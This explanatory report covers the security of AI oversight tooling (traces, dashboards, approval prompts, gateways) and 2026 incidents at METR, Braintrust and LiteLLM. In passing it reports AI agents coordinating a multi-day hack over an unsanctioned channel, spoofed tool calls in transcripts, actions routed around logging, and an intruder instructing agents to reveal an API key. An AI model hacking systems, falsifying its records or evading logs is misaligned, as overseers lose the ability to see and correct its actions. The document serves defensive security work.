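# Security of the tools people use to oversee AI systems: dashboards, transcript viewers, approval prompts and logs

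## How people watch AI systems, and what can go wrong with the tools

People oversee deployed AI systems through other software. They read dashboards, logs and transcripts, and approve or reject actions when prompted. An oversight channel is any path that carries information about an AI system to a person, or a person's decisions to the system. These channels matter most for agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps, because an agent may do a lot of work before anyone checks it.

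The tools people use to oversee AI systems are ordinary software and have the same problems as other software. Someone has to write them, host them and decide who can log in. In 2025 and 2026, several of them leaked data, lost records or showed people false information.

### The path of one email

Suppose a purchasing manager at a small company asks an agent to email a revised order to a supplier. The agent's process is the program running around the model. It passes the request to the model, reads the reply and carries out any tool calls in it. Here the reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names the email tool and gives the recipient, subject and text. The company controls the agent's process, but the model usually runs on its provider's machines.

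Traffic to the model often goes through a gateway, a server that passes requests to model providers and often handles keys, spending limits, filters and logging. The company may run the gateway or rent it from a vendor. Some gateways instead sit between the agent and its tools. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes one of these. When the email call passes through, the gateway itself records the authenticated person for whom the agent acts, an identifier for the job that person delegated, the tool and the time. The agent can add labels, such as a task name, but Mishra and Sharad treat those as untrusted hints.

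While an agent runs, recording code builds a trace, a structured record of the run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and timings. Many products follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a trace laid out as a tree, with one entry for the whole agent run and entries beneath it for each model call and tool call. The company's developers choose how much detail to record.

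The trace then goes to a store, where people can view it through a dashboard. The programs that record, send, store and display events make up the log pipeline. Companies often buy the last part of this pipeline as an observability platform, a product that collects, stores and displays traces, such as LangSmith or Braintrust. An outside vendor may then hold the record of the email, even if nobody decided that it should. According to Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents sends traces to OpenAI's own servers by default, although developers can send them to another vendor.

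Raw traces are hard to read, so the dashboard usually turns them into a transcript, a readable version of the run that sometimes includes the model's written reasoning. A live viewer is a page that shows a run as it happens, or its transcript afterwards. When the reviewer reads about the email, she sees one program's rendering of a copy stored by another program.

An approval prompt is a screen that asks a person to allow or refuse an action the agent proposes, in this case before the email is sent. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, describes the process. A developer lists the tools that need review. When the model calls one of them, the software saves the state of the run and pauses. The manager can approve the draft, change the recipient first, or reject the email with a reason that goes back to the model. The run resumes only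 after the manager decides.

The manager can approve or reject an action only if it is on the developer's list of actions that need approval. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

### Four properties of a trustworthy channel

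Security engineers conventionally want three properties in a system that holds information: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (the information is true and nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). Oversight channels also need completeness, meaning nothing relevant is missing, because a reviewer who sees nine accurate entries out of ten may miss the only one that mattered.

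The email to the supplier might contain prices and bank details, and every stage that keeps a copy is another place where a stranger could read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the specification for these records, warns that message contents are "likely to contain sensitive information" and makes recording them optional. Developers can also apply redaction, which removes secrets or personal data from a record before it is stored.

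Protecting confidentiality this way makes the record less complete. With the default settings in OpenTelemetry's walkthrough, a trace includes model names, durations and counts of tokens (the units of text that models process), but not prompt text or tool arguments. The reviewer would see that the email tool ran and how long it took, but not who received the message or what it said. Developers can fill this gap by recording full content, but doing so creates a store of sensitive correspondence.

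Logs also have gaps when an action bypasses the point where it would be recorded. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that if the agent sends the email by some route other than the gateway, their system produces no direct signal, and an investigator can only notice that an expected record is missing. The lack of an entry may mean that nothing happened or that the recording failed. Even a full log may not show which job an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad prove that when one agent works on two jobs at once, the same log can fit more than one way of dividing its actions between the jobs, unless each action was labelled with its job at the time.

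Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of such gaps:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should exist according to a rule or list, and M is the number of those events with at least one validated record. Suppose the company requires a trace entry for every email. The mail server, which the agent does not control, counts 40 outgoing messages in a day, and the traces contain entries for 38 of them, so C is 0.95. N must come from a source other than the traces. A reviewer who took N from the traces would get 38 out of 38 and miss the two unrecorded emails. Brömme cautions that even C = 1 does not prove completeness, because the list of expected events may be incomplete.

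A real case resembles this example. Postmark, an email delivery company, reports that someone published a software package impersonating it, built up trust over 15 versions, and then released a version that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. If an agent used this package to email one recipient, a trace of its request would presumably have shown that recipient correctly without revealing the copy. Postmark told users to remove the package and check their email logs, which a mail service can keep independently of the agent. The researcher who found the package estimated that it may have affected 300 organisations and taken between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Those figures rest on a guess that about a fifth of the people who downloaded the package were using it, so they are order-of-magnitude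 estimates at best.

A record's integrity can fail in ordinary ways. When the manager changes an email's recipient in LangChain's approval step, the email goes to the new address, but the model's message still contains the old one. Someone who later reads only that message would get the recipient wrong. By default, the software adds a note about the change, but developers can switch it off.

An approval has integrity only if the reviewer sees the real action, such as the email an agent wants to send, and her answer controls that action and no other. Trusted rendering addresses the first requirement by building what the reviewer sees from the real action, in code the agent cannot alter. Effect binding addresses the second by tying each approval to one exact action, so that nothing else can run under it. Configuration errors can also violate the second requirement. LangChain warns that an approval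 rule that gives inconsistent answers can let an action run after the reviewer has refused it.

Designers must decide what happens when a logging or approval channel breaks. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging tool that falls back to a local file when it cannot reach the remote store, and whose failures never block the agent. An agent using it can send an email even if the record of that email is lost. A company could instead hold the email until logging works again, but then a fault in the log pipeline would stop its business. The stakes are higher for access and approval checks, because a check that fails open lets everyone through when it breaks, at a time when nobody is watching. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend the opposite default, in which agents stop in uncertain situations and hand the matter to a human reviewer.

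### Where the trouble comes from

Outside intruders are the most familiar threat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes two such incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key through a dashboard that one of METR's researchers used to run agents. An API key is a secret string that lets its holder use a service in the owner's name. In early May, attackers who seemed to be after money probed METR's public systems at length. The maker of the fake Postmark package was also an outsider, but didn't need to break in because users installed the package themselves.

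A third party can also cause harm just by supplying text. If the agent treats words in the supplier's reply as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, it might forward the company's prices to someone who should not have them. Brömme observes that people need to reconstruct such incidents as well as prevent them. Investigators will want to know which outside text the agent read, what instructions it contained, which checks ran and what the agent did next. A trace that keeps only the outgoing email lacks most of this information.

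The agent being watched is another source of risk. According to METR (2026), OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent can also damage a record without any such behaviour. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a software-update agent deletes firewall logs because a user asks it to and its permissions allow it.

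Some failures happen without an attacker. METR's public transcript viewer used a database that was supposed to exclude material from sensitive models, but METR found that some of this material had got in by accident.

These sources combine easily. An intruder who steers a trusted agent acts under the agent's real identity, and the agencies warn that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. In such a case, a reviewer checking the supplier email would see a known agent using a permitted tool and nothing wrong in any field.

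Oversight tools attract intruders because they gather sensitive data and credentials in one place. A trace store may hold the prompts, outputs and tool results of every agent in the company, and a gateway may hold the API keys used to run them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes agent systems in general as "an attractive target" because they bring together prompts, organisational data and API keys. A stolen key has immediate cash value because whoever holds it can run expensive models at the owner's expense. METR suspects that the March attacker was searching newly registered websites for tools of this sort to harvest keys, and it thinks the May attackers may have wanted access to frontier models.

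### Trust domains

A trust domain is a set of machines and accounts that one party controls, so that a break-in to one part endangers the rest. This matters for oversight because a record's independence depends on where a program writes it. Brömme argues that evidence is weaker when the agent, the logging code, the signing keys and the auditing tool all sit in one trust domain, because whoever controls the agent may also control the record of what it did. He regards an agent's report on itself as useful but insufficient.

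AlSayyad and colleagues' logging tool runs inside the agent's process, where it wraps the agent's functions and records when each one starts, finishes or fails. This lets it capture things that an outside observer can't easily see, including the reasoning text that the model returns. But a fault or a hostile program in that process could also interfere with the logging.

The alternative is to record the agent's traffic in transit. Kainan and Hershman describe a proxy, an intermediary server that logs the model and tool calls passing through it without relying on the agent's software to report them. In the email example, the mail server's log is even more independent, since another party holds it and it records what was sent, whatever the agent reported. Outside records tend to be less detailed, and they miss any traffic that takes another route. Investigators want both kinds of record because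 a discrepancy between them is often the first sign of trouble.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance similarly recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs, and requiring human approval before audit records can be deleted. Kainan and Hershman also propose moving the decision to accept an agent's work to a separate platform, which would reject the work if its record is missing or fails verification. Neither their paper nor Brömme's reports a test of the design it proposes, though the underlying reasoning does not depend on one.

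Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident. For instance, a chain of hashes (short digital fingerprints of each entry) lets a reader detect later changes to old entries. Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced an unchanged record, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact. Similarly, in Brömme's analysis, a well-protected record can support the claim that a manager's approval existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but it cannot establish that she understood what she was approving.

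### Flaws and exploited flaws

The cases below are publicly documented, and we preferred those that the affected organisation has confirmed. This favours organisations that publish their own failures, so the number of cases from a company is a poor measure of its security.

The discovery of a flaw doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. Of METR's two incidents, only the first involved a flaw that an attacker is known to have exploited. In March, the attacker used a weakness in the dashboard to take a key and spend METR's credits. In May, an independent security researcher discovered that a bug in the transcript viewer could expose unpublished data and reported it to METR, which took the affected service offline and paid a reward. The attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time had some incidental contact with the same service, but METR found no indication that they discovered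 the bug or reached any non-public data.

When investigators find "no indication" in the logs that anyone used a flaw, that finding is only as reliable as the logs are complete. An organisation that recorded every query can say with some confidence that nobody used the flaw, but one that kept few records may find nothing because it didn't record the evidence.

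## METR's exposed agent dashboard and transcript viewer, 2026

METR often tests AI models for dangerous abilities before their release. For 2026, METR's *Updates* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists two exercises in which staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. METR also investigated the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which has its own section below.

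METR's work requires access that few outsiders get. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks from agents inside AI companies, and learned nonpublic facts about how those companies use them. A weakness in METR's tools for running agents and reading transcripts could therefore expose confidential information from four competing developers.

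Nearly everything the public knows about METR's two security incidents comes from an update METR published on 31 August 2026. The trade press added some interpretation but no independent evidence. METR investigated the incidents with Calif, a security consultancy. Before publishing the update, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made some minor wording changes in response.

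### Four categories of data

METR sorts its data by sensitivity, and the categories matter for judging both incidents:

1. Published data, such as transcripts and evaluation results that anyone can read.
2. Generic model access, meaning unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models, and the API keys for those models.
3. Sensitive model access, meaning results and outputs from private models, or any output that includes hidden reasoning (the written reasoning that a developer does not show its customers). API keys belong here if they unlock hidden reasoning, non-public models or models without their usual safeguards.
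4. Highly sensitive information, such as a developer's model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

METR puts information barriers around the third and fourth categories and tries to keep the first two easy for researchers to work with. This seems reasonable, since restricting everything would slow research. But both incidents began in the second category, where the controls were lighter.

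### March: a login check that failed open

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, using a "vibe-coded" dashboard that an AI model had largely written. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for the account that METR uses for public models.

The login check failed open, letting everyone in when it broke, and the dashboard was exposed to the internet for several days. METR wrote that the fault "silently disabled authentication" but did not explain what caused it. If the check had failed closed, the researcher would have been locked out too and would soon have noticed.

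METR suspects the intruder found the site through public lists of newly issued website certificates. If so, keeping the address private would have been a poor defence.

An open agent dashboard is more dangerous than an open log because outsiders can use it to instruct the agents as well as read information. The intruder messaged the researcher's agents directly, obtained the API key from one of them, and set up lasting access to the server. Over three weeks, the intruder used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000. Although the page was open only for days, the theft could continue because a stolen key keeps working until someone cancels it.

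The model's developer, which METR did not name, had granted the credits for free. The $600,000 is therefore their commercial value, not a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* points out that another victim might have had to pay the bill.

One of METR's controls did limit the damage. The researcher had no access to data or keys in the third and fourth categories, so the server could not expose them. A key from the third category could have let a stranger use an unreleased model, or a model with its safeguards off, which would have been much more serious than spent credits.

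METR's other controls could do little to protect a server outside its own infrastructure. METR managed logins centrally, used isolated networks and had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is an auditor's opinion that an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. Such an audit would not normally cover a machine that one employee rents.

### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

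The theft of $29,000 a day did not stand out at METR, partly because evaluations use very large numbers of tokens anyway. Staff who test unreleased models also see many odd errors, including frequent spurious notices that they have hit a rate limit, which is a cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Staff had got used to these notices, and any genuine warning caused by the thief's traffic would have looked much the same.

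METR also had an internal usage dashboard that might have settled the matter. But while the agent dashboard was open to strangers, not all users could see the usage dashboard's data on rate-limited requests. Someone without that data could wrongly conclude that the provider was not refusing any requests.

For most companies, the provider's bill is a further safeguard because it comes from outside the customer's trust domain and someone in accounts has to approve it. METR was using free credits, so it received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on keys like this one. The volume of model use had been suspicious all along, but staff recognised the problem only after comparing it with the work METR had planned. They found a large rise that did not belong to any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server.

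Some gateways now offer the kind of controls METR lacked. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes spend limits, introduced in June 2026, that block further requests once total spending reaches a set budget. One of Cloudflare's examples, a limit of $200 a day per user, would have held three weeks of theft to $4,200, but an organisation that runs large evaluations would need a much higher limit.

In August 2026 Cloudflare added a warning for abnormal use. The gateway flags a session if it costs more than both an organisation-wide threshold and 95% of the user's sessions over the past 30 days. If 95% of a user's sessions cost under $40 and the organisation's threshold is $100, a $150 session would be flagged but a $60 one would not. This should work well for users whose costs are steady, but it is less sensitive for those whose ordinary sessions range from a few dollars to several thousand, as METR's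 roughly do.

Both controls apply only to traffic that passes through the gateway. To rely on them, a company has to keep the provider's key in the gateway and give each agent a separate credential that works only there. An intruder who stole that credential would still be subject to the limit. But the gateway then holds every key, a risk the next section discusses through the cases of Braintrust and LiteLLM.

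### May: a public viewer connected to unpublished data

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They were using agents to search for weaknesses in METR's public systems, and were also trying to phish its staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it worked out the extent of the attack, and cut its staff's access to sensitive data.

One of the public services was a transcript viewer, where outsiders can read the agent runs that METR publishes. METR had accidentally exposed a database query function through this viewer. The function was read-only, so a stranger could not have used it to alter transcripts, and the only risk was to confidentiality. It returned only public data by default, but a bug also allowed access to unpublished evaluations.

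The flaw was more serious because the database contained some sensitive third-category data by mistake. If it had held only second-category data, as METR intended, the bug could have exposed only early results about publicly available models, a modest leak. In March, tight permissions had kept a bad fault from reaching anything sensitive. There was also a barrier in May, but some sensitive data had been stored outside it.

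METR's emergency shutdown happened to close the security hole for a few days, because it took the query function offline along with everything else. METR then restored the function without noticing the bug, and learned of it only when the independent researcher reported it.

### How strong is the evidence that nothing leaked?

METR gives several reasons for believing that the attackers did not read any non-public data. They touched the query function only during a broad sweep of METR's systems, before METR knew about the attack, and did not try again after METR restored the service. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to discover the bug, exploit it, work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them, all without causing any error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

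This is a good argument, because people exploring an unfamiliar database make mistakes, and mistakes usually produce errors. But it works only if METR recorded those errors, and METR's later decision to log more database queries and API use suggests that its earlier records had gaps.

The point about error messages also applies most strongly to the sensitive transcripts. Someone who wanted any unpublished evaluation, rather than a particular one, would have needed fewer steps to reach it. An outsider was able to find the bug, and did so during the same period that the attackers were using agents to hunt for flaws. METR's reasons also mostly concern the attackers it was already watching. If some other visitor had found the bug, the only trace would be in the same logs.

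METR is probably right that nobody took sensitive data. It rightly qualifies the claim with "to the best of our knowledge" and acknowledges that some sensitive output was accessible in principle.

### What METR repaired

After the March theft, METR withdrew all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, kept a copy of it for investigation, and replaced the credentials on it. METR also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company concerned. Its investigation, in which agents did part of the forensic work, found no compromise beyond the single key. Calif checked the findings and made its own assessment.

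The longer-term repairs, which METR described as accurate on 30 July 2026, answer different failures.

| What went wrong | What METR changed |
|---|---|
| A METR key was on a researcher's personal server | Clearer and broader rules for employees and contractors about METR credentials and data on outside machines |
| A dashboard with a broken login went public | A formal security review for researchers who deploy public applications |
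| Staff took the theft for ordinary heavy use | Wider monitoring, fewer false alarms, spending alerts where possible and monitoring for unusual key use |
| A stolen key stayed useful for weeks | Shorter lifetimes for credentials |
| A public viewer could reach unpublished data | A separate environment for public applications |
| Investigators had to infer what the attackers did not reach | More logging of database queries and API use |

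The separate environment is the most important of these. Previously, the same query function could reach both public and unpublished evaluations, and only a restriction in that function kept them apart. One bug in that restriction was enough to expose the unpublished material. METR now runs its public applications in an environment isolated from its internal infrastructure, which splits one trust domain into two. Transcript viewers will still have bugs, but a similar bug or a misconfiguration should now expose only what the public environment contains.

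Separating the internal systems from the public ones does not protect a sensitive transcript that carries the wrong label when a person or program copies it across, because METR itself would be publishing it. The mistake in May was of this kind, and none of the repairs METR lists is aimed specifically at it. A natural precaution would be to check each transcript's model and contents against an approved list when it is copied, and to hold back anything that does not match.

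The new spending alerts work only if someone reads and believes them, whereas a spending limit stops a thief automatically. METR's staff had been dismissing warnings for good reason, so METR's effort to reduce false alarms may matter as much as the alerts themselves.

### Secure defaults for self-hosted dashboards

Rules and reviews suit an organisation that has people to enforce them. METR hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. According to its list of updates, it had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Many people who host a dashboard on their own server lack such staff and funding, and are likely to keep the software's default settings.

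Arize's Phoenix, a program for collecting and viewing traces that users can run on their own machines, is a useful comparison. It gained a login in September 2024, which Arize's *Authentication and RBAC* (2024) described as a long-requested feature, but the login stayed off by default for two more years. Arize explained in its documentation that a user might be trying Phoenix for the first time or running it on a private network. Turning the login on later stopped Phoenix from collecting traces until the operator created API keys, and Arize advised operators to schedule some downtime for the change.

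Meanwhile, running Phoenix without a login became riskier. In July 2026 Arize added an interface that let outside agents do anything Phoenix's existing programming interface allowed, and the new interface required no credentials if the login was off. From August, according to Arize's *Release notes*, Phoenix could also forward requests to model providers using keys stored on the server. An installation open to the internet could then put its owner's credits at risk as well as the traces, much as the METR researcher's dashboard did.

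In the entry for 2 November 2026, Arize confirms that Phoenix 21 changed the defaults so that the program listens on the loopback address, which only software on the same machine can reach. The login is now on by default if an operator makes Phoenix reachable over a network or runs it in Docker, a common way of packaging server software. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, a directory of such tools, dates version 21.0.0 to 30 October and adds that operators must now replace the default administrator password before they first log in. That password was printed in the documentation and had been the same on every new installation unless the operator set another.

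Arize labels this a breaking change, meaning that some existing set-ups will stop working until their operators adjust them. This is a large part of why such changes come late. The developers of OpenTelemetry's Collector, a widely used program that receives traces and passes them on, began discussing a local-only default in September 2022. They first added a warning, then let users opt in, and finally changed the default in June 2024, prompted by a security audit and a reported vulnerability, according to OpenTelemetry's *Hardening the Collector Episode 1*.

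Cloudflare took a less disruptive but less safe approach. From November 2026, its new AI gateways require authentication, and owners cannot turn it off. Older gateways without authentication can keep running unchanged, according to the notice reproduced in Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*. This avoids breaking existing systems, but it leaves open older gateways that their owners may have forgotten.

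Better defaults alone would probably not have prevented the March theft. Secure defaults protect operators who don't choose their own settings, but the METR researcher deliberately made the dashboard public with a login, which then stopped working. Preventing that requires the login check to fail closed, denying access when it stops working.

A 2026 flaw in a server that lets AI agents use the services of Telnyx, a communications company, let callers without credentials use the operator's stored keys. The server was reachable from the network by default, and its login check accepted callers who presented no credential. The server then used the operator's keys to act for them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81098*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The developers have since made the server listen only locally by default and require a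 key from every caller.

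## Keys and logs held by intermediaries: Braintrust and LiteLLM, 2026

The Telnyx flaw was dangerous because the server stored its operator's keys. Gateways and evaluation platforms also store keys, often for many teams or companies.

A gateway needs a model provider's key because it sends requests to the model. An evaluation platform, which companies use to test and score AI outputs, also has to call models, for example to compare how several respond to a customer's prompts or to have one grade another's answers. The provider bills the key's owner, so the vendor usually asks each customer to supply its own key. A product that only stores and displays traces doesn't need a provider key.

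Paganini (2026) points out in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that a thief who uses a stolen key, as METR's intruder did, looks like a legitimate user, so ordinary security controls often miss the theft. If the key has broad permissions, the thief may be able to run models and also open files the owner has stored with the provider.

### The intrusion at Braintrust

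Braintrust sells a platform for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. On 4 May 2026, after receiving a report of suspicious behaviour, it found that an intruder had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The intruder could probably access provider keys that customers had stored with Braintrust, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust locked the account, restricted access to related systems and replaced its internal secrets. The next day it emailed customers a list of signs of the intrusion to look for, and recommended that they all replace any organisation-wide provider keys they used on its platform.

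Braintrust confirmed that the intrusion had affected one customer. Three more had reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage, which Braintrust was investigating with them. It had found no wider exposure, but it warned the administrators of every organisation that had stored a provider key. The count of one to four customers is probably a minimum, because customers discover this kind of theft mainly by noticing odd usage, which took METR's staff weeks. A thief can also copy a key and wait before using it.

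Braintrust's notice, which Paganini quotes, described "a security incident that involved unauthorized access to one of our AWS accounts". SecurityWeek called it a data breach. "Incident" is accurate but vague, since companies also use it for outages and failed attacks. Customers needed to know whether the intruder could have copied their keys, and Braintrust's advice to replace all of them was a clearer answer than either term.

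When Paganini reported on the notice on 9 May, the investigation was still going on and Braintrust had published no cause, so customers could not judge whether a new key stored there would be any safer. Braintrust planned to show when each stored key was last changed and by whom. This would help a customer confirm that it had replaced a key, but would not reveal that an intruder had read one. Customers also had to cancel the old keys with the model provider, because deleting a key from Braintrust's settings does not disable a copy that a thief already holds.

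Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that every evaluation, observability and gateway tool a company adopts becomes "a credential warehouse". One break-in at such a vendor can expose many customers' accounts at many model providers.

### Keys in LiteLLM's logs

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies run on their own machines, so they don't have to give their provider keys to a vendor. The company behind it, also called LiteLLM, reported one serious logging fault and two malicious releases in 2026.

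The logging fault involved guardrails, which are filters that check requests to a model or its replies and which operators can write themselves. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), if a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short result, the gateway could copy the request into its records, including the login headers that carry the sender's key. Administrators could then see keys in the spend logs, and anyone with access to the company's trace store could see them there. The keys could also reach other observability products that received the same data.

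The fault exposed working keys to people who had permission to read logs but no reason to hold keys. It did not let anyone bypass a login. LiteLLM dated the incident to 18 March and fixed the fault in version 1.82.3. Because the update did not clean up old records, LiteLLM also told operators of such guardrails to check their stored records, replace any keys that might have appeared in them and restrict who could read the logs. It listed the fault's duration as "unknown", so operators could not easily narrow the search by date.

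### The malicious release of 24 March

Six days later, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes its software, used a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had tampered with five days earlier. Dholakia and Jaff believe the infected scanner read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and they name three weaknesses that let it do so: all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, long-lived publishing credentials were stored there, and the pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it would run, so it picked up the infected one.

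An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that used LiteLLM, found the malware because a programming error in it used up all the memory on his computer, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Better-written malware might have remained available for much longer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who ran its official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, were unaffected because the image fixed its components at specific versions.

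### The malicious release of 21 October

The October attack began with a key exposed by mistake in May. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that on 27 May a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents was added to one of the company's public code repositories. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

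It still worked 136 days later. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent tool and took an access token for GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control over every repository.

The attacker then collected more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that secret-stealing programs had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the malicious release, which matches the date LiteLLM gave. LiteLLM apparently noticed nothing during those 11 days.

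On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version. It appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. They had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the people with access to them were asleep. LiteLLM said customers on the private enterprise release were not affected.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware collected cloud logins, saved browser passwords and the provider keys in the gateway's database. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

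The security company Wiz estimated that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims may be much smaller, because automated build systems can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals who do this usually want to run models on someone else's account, a practice called LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

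Martin also reports that investigators linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP and that Australian police have charged two alleged members. LiteLLM did not identify the October attacker.

### Why the repairs after March did not prevent October

LiteLLM announced a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March (Dholakia, 2026, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). Security scans and tests now ran in isolated environments, releases had a separate repository, and the pipeline could publish to PyPI without a long-lived password. LiteLLM also began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. These were good responses to the March attack because they would have made it much harder for an infected scanner to publish anything.

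They did not protect against someone who had taken over the owner's account. The attacker first proposed a change to the release repository, but its strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn those rules off. The pipeline had no password to steal, but whoever controlled the GitHub organisation could control what it built. For the same reason, users who checked the signature on the October container image would have found it valid.

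LiteLLM had another safeguard, which it had loosened that same week. Normally an authorised engineer started a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. To publish fixes faster, LiteLLM temporarily let any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and so could do both. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the rule anyway, and they think the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention.

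LiteLLM may have loosened the rule partly because of other security work. From 6 to 27 October it was privately distributing a fix for a critical flaw, described below, so it had to build, test and publish every release twice. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, write that this took up most of the release engineers' time for three weeks, when the company was already publishing more fixes for older versions. LiteLLM does not say in either of its accounts that this workload led to the looser rule, but the timing makes it plausible.

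The company had been working on security in the meantime. Dholakia and Jaffer report in *August Townhall Updates* that it made 79 security fixes in a month, 23 of them to protect credentials and personal data, and hired a director of security. On 8 September LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor assesses how well controls worked over a period. The leaked master key had by then been usable for more than three months, though the audit may have covered an earlier period. Most of this work went into the product and its pipeline, but the attacker got in through an experimental internal tool.

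After the October attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries, removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for every internal system. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key, and its *Docker Image Security Guide* explains that each release run gets a short-lived certificate instead. This leaves no signing key for an intruder to copy and use later. The change would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that receives the certificate.

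In November, LiteLLM also announced changes to its release frequency, a trial of a long-term support version, and a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, with fixes still to come. Fewer releases should at least reduce the pressure to relax the approval rule. More direct remedies for what happened in October would be to confirm that someone has cancelled each exposed key, give agents tokens that can only propose changes, and adopt an approval rule that no single account can switch off.

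### Flaws in gateways that were already running

Attackers can also target gateways directly. Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet, and Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that 9.6% of them, nearly 300, either accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login on the part of the gateway that connects agents to tools, and confirmed that it was exploitable on hundreds of gateways. Another flaw let someone who had already gained access run programs on the host machine and potentially reach the company's cloud accounts. The scan did not measure how many of the exposed gateways attackers had stolen from.

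LiteLLM's advisories describe several other flaws from 2026. A flaw in the code that checks callers' keys put the gateway's database at risk. A researcher reported it through the company's reward programme. Another flaw could give strangers access to management functions, but only if three conditions held. Veria Labs, a security firm that LiteLLM hired after March, found a critical login flaw that affected only gateways with an optional login method turned on. LiteLLM has fixed all three flaws.

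The critical flaw that LiteLLM fixed privately in October affected only customers with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach an affected gateway over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and in some configurations could then run programs on the machine. LiteLLM gave the fix to those customers on 6 October and published it on 27 October. Jensen and colleagues explain that attackers can now use an AI model to compare a new release with the old one to find the flaw it repairs. They assume attacks will begin when a fix comes out, even if nobody has published an advisory.

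Distributing the fix was harder than building it. LiteLLM struggled to make sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it, so the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. LiteLLM made the private registry permanent on 12 November. When it announced the plan, it was still considering how to include users of the free version, who would otherwise remain exposed longer than paying customers.

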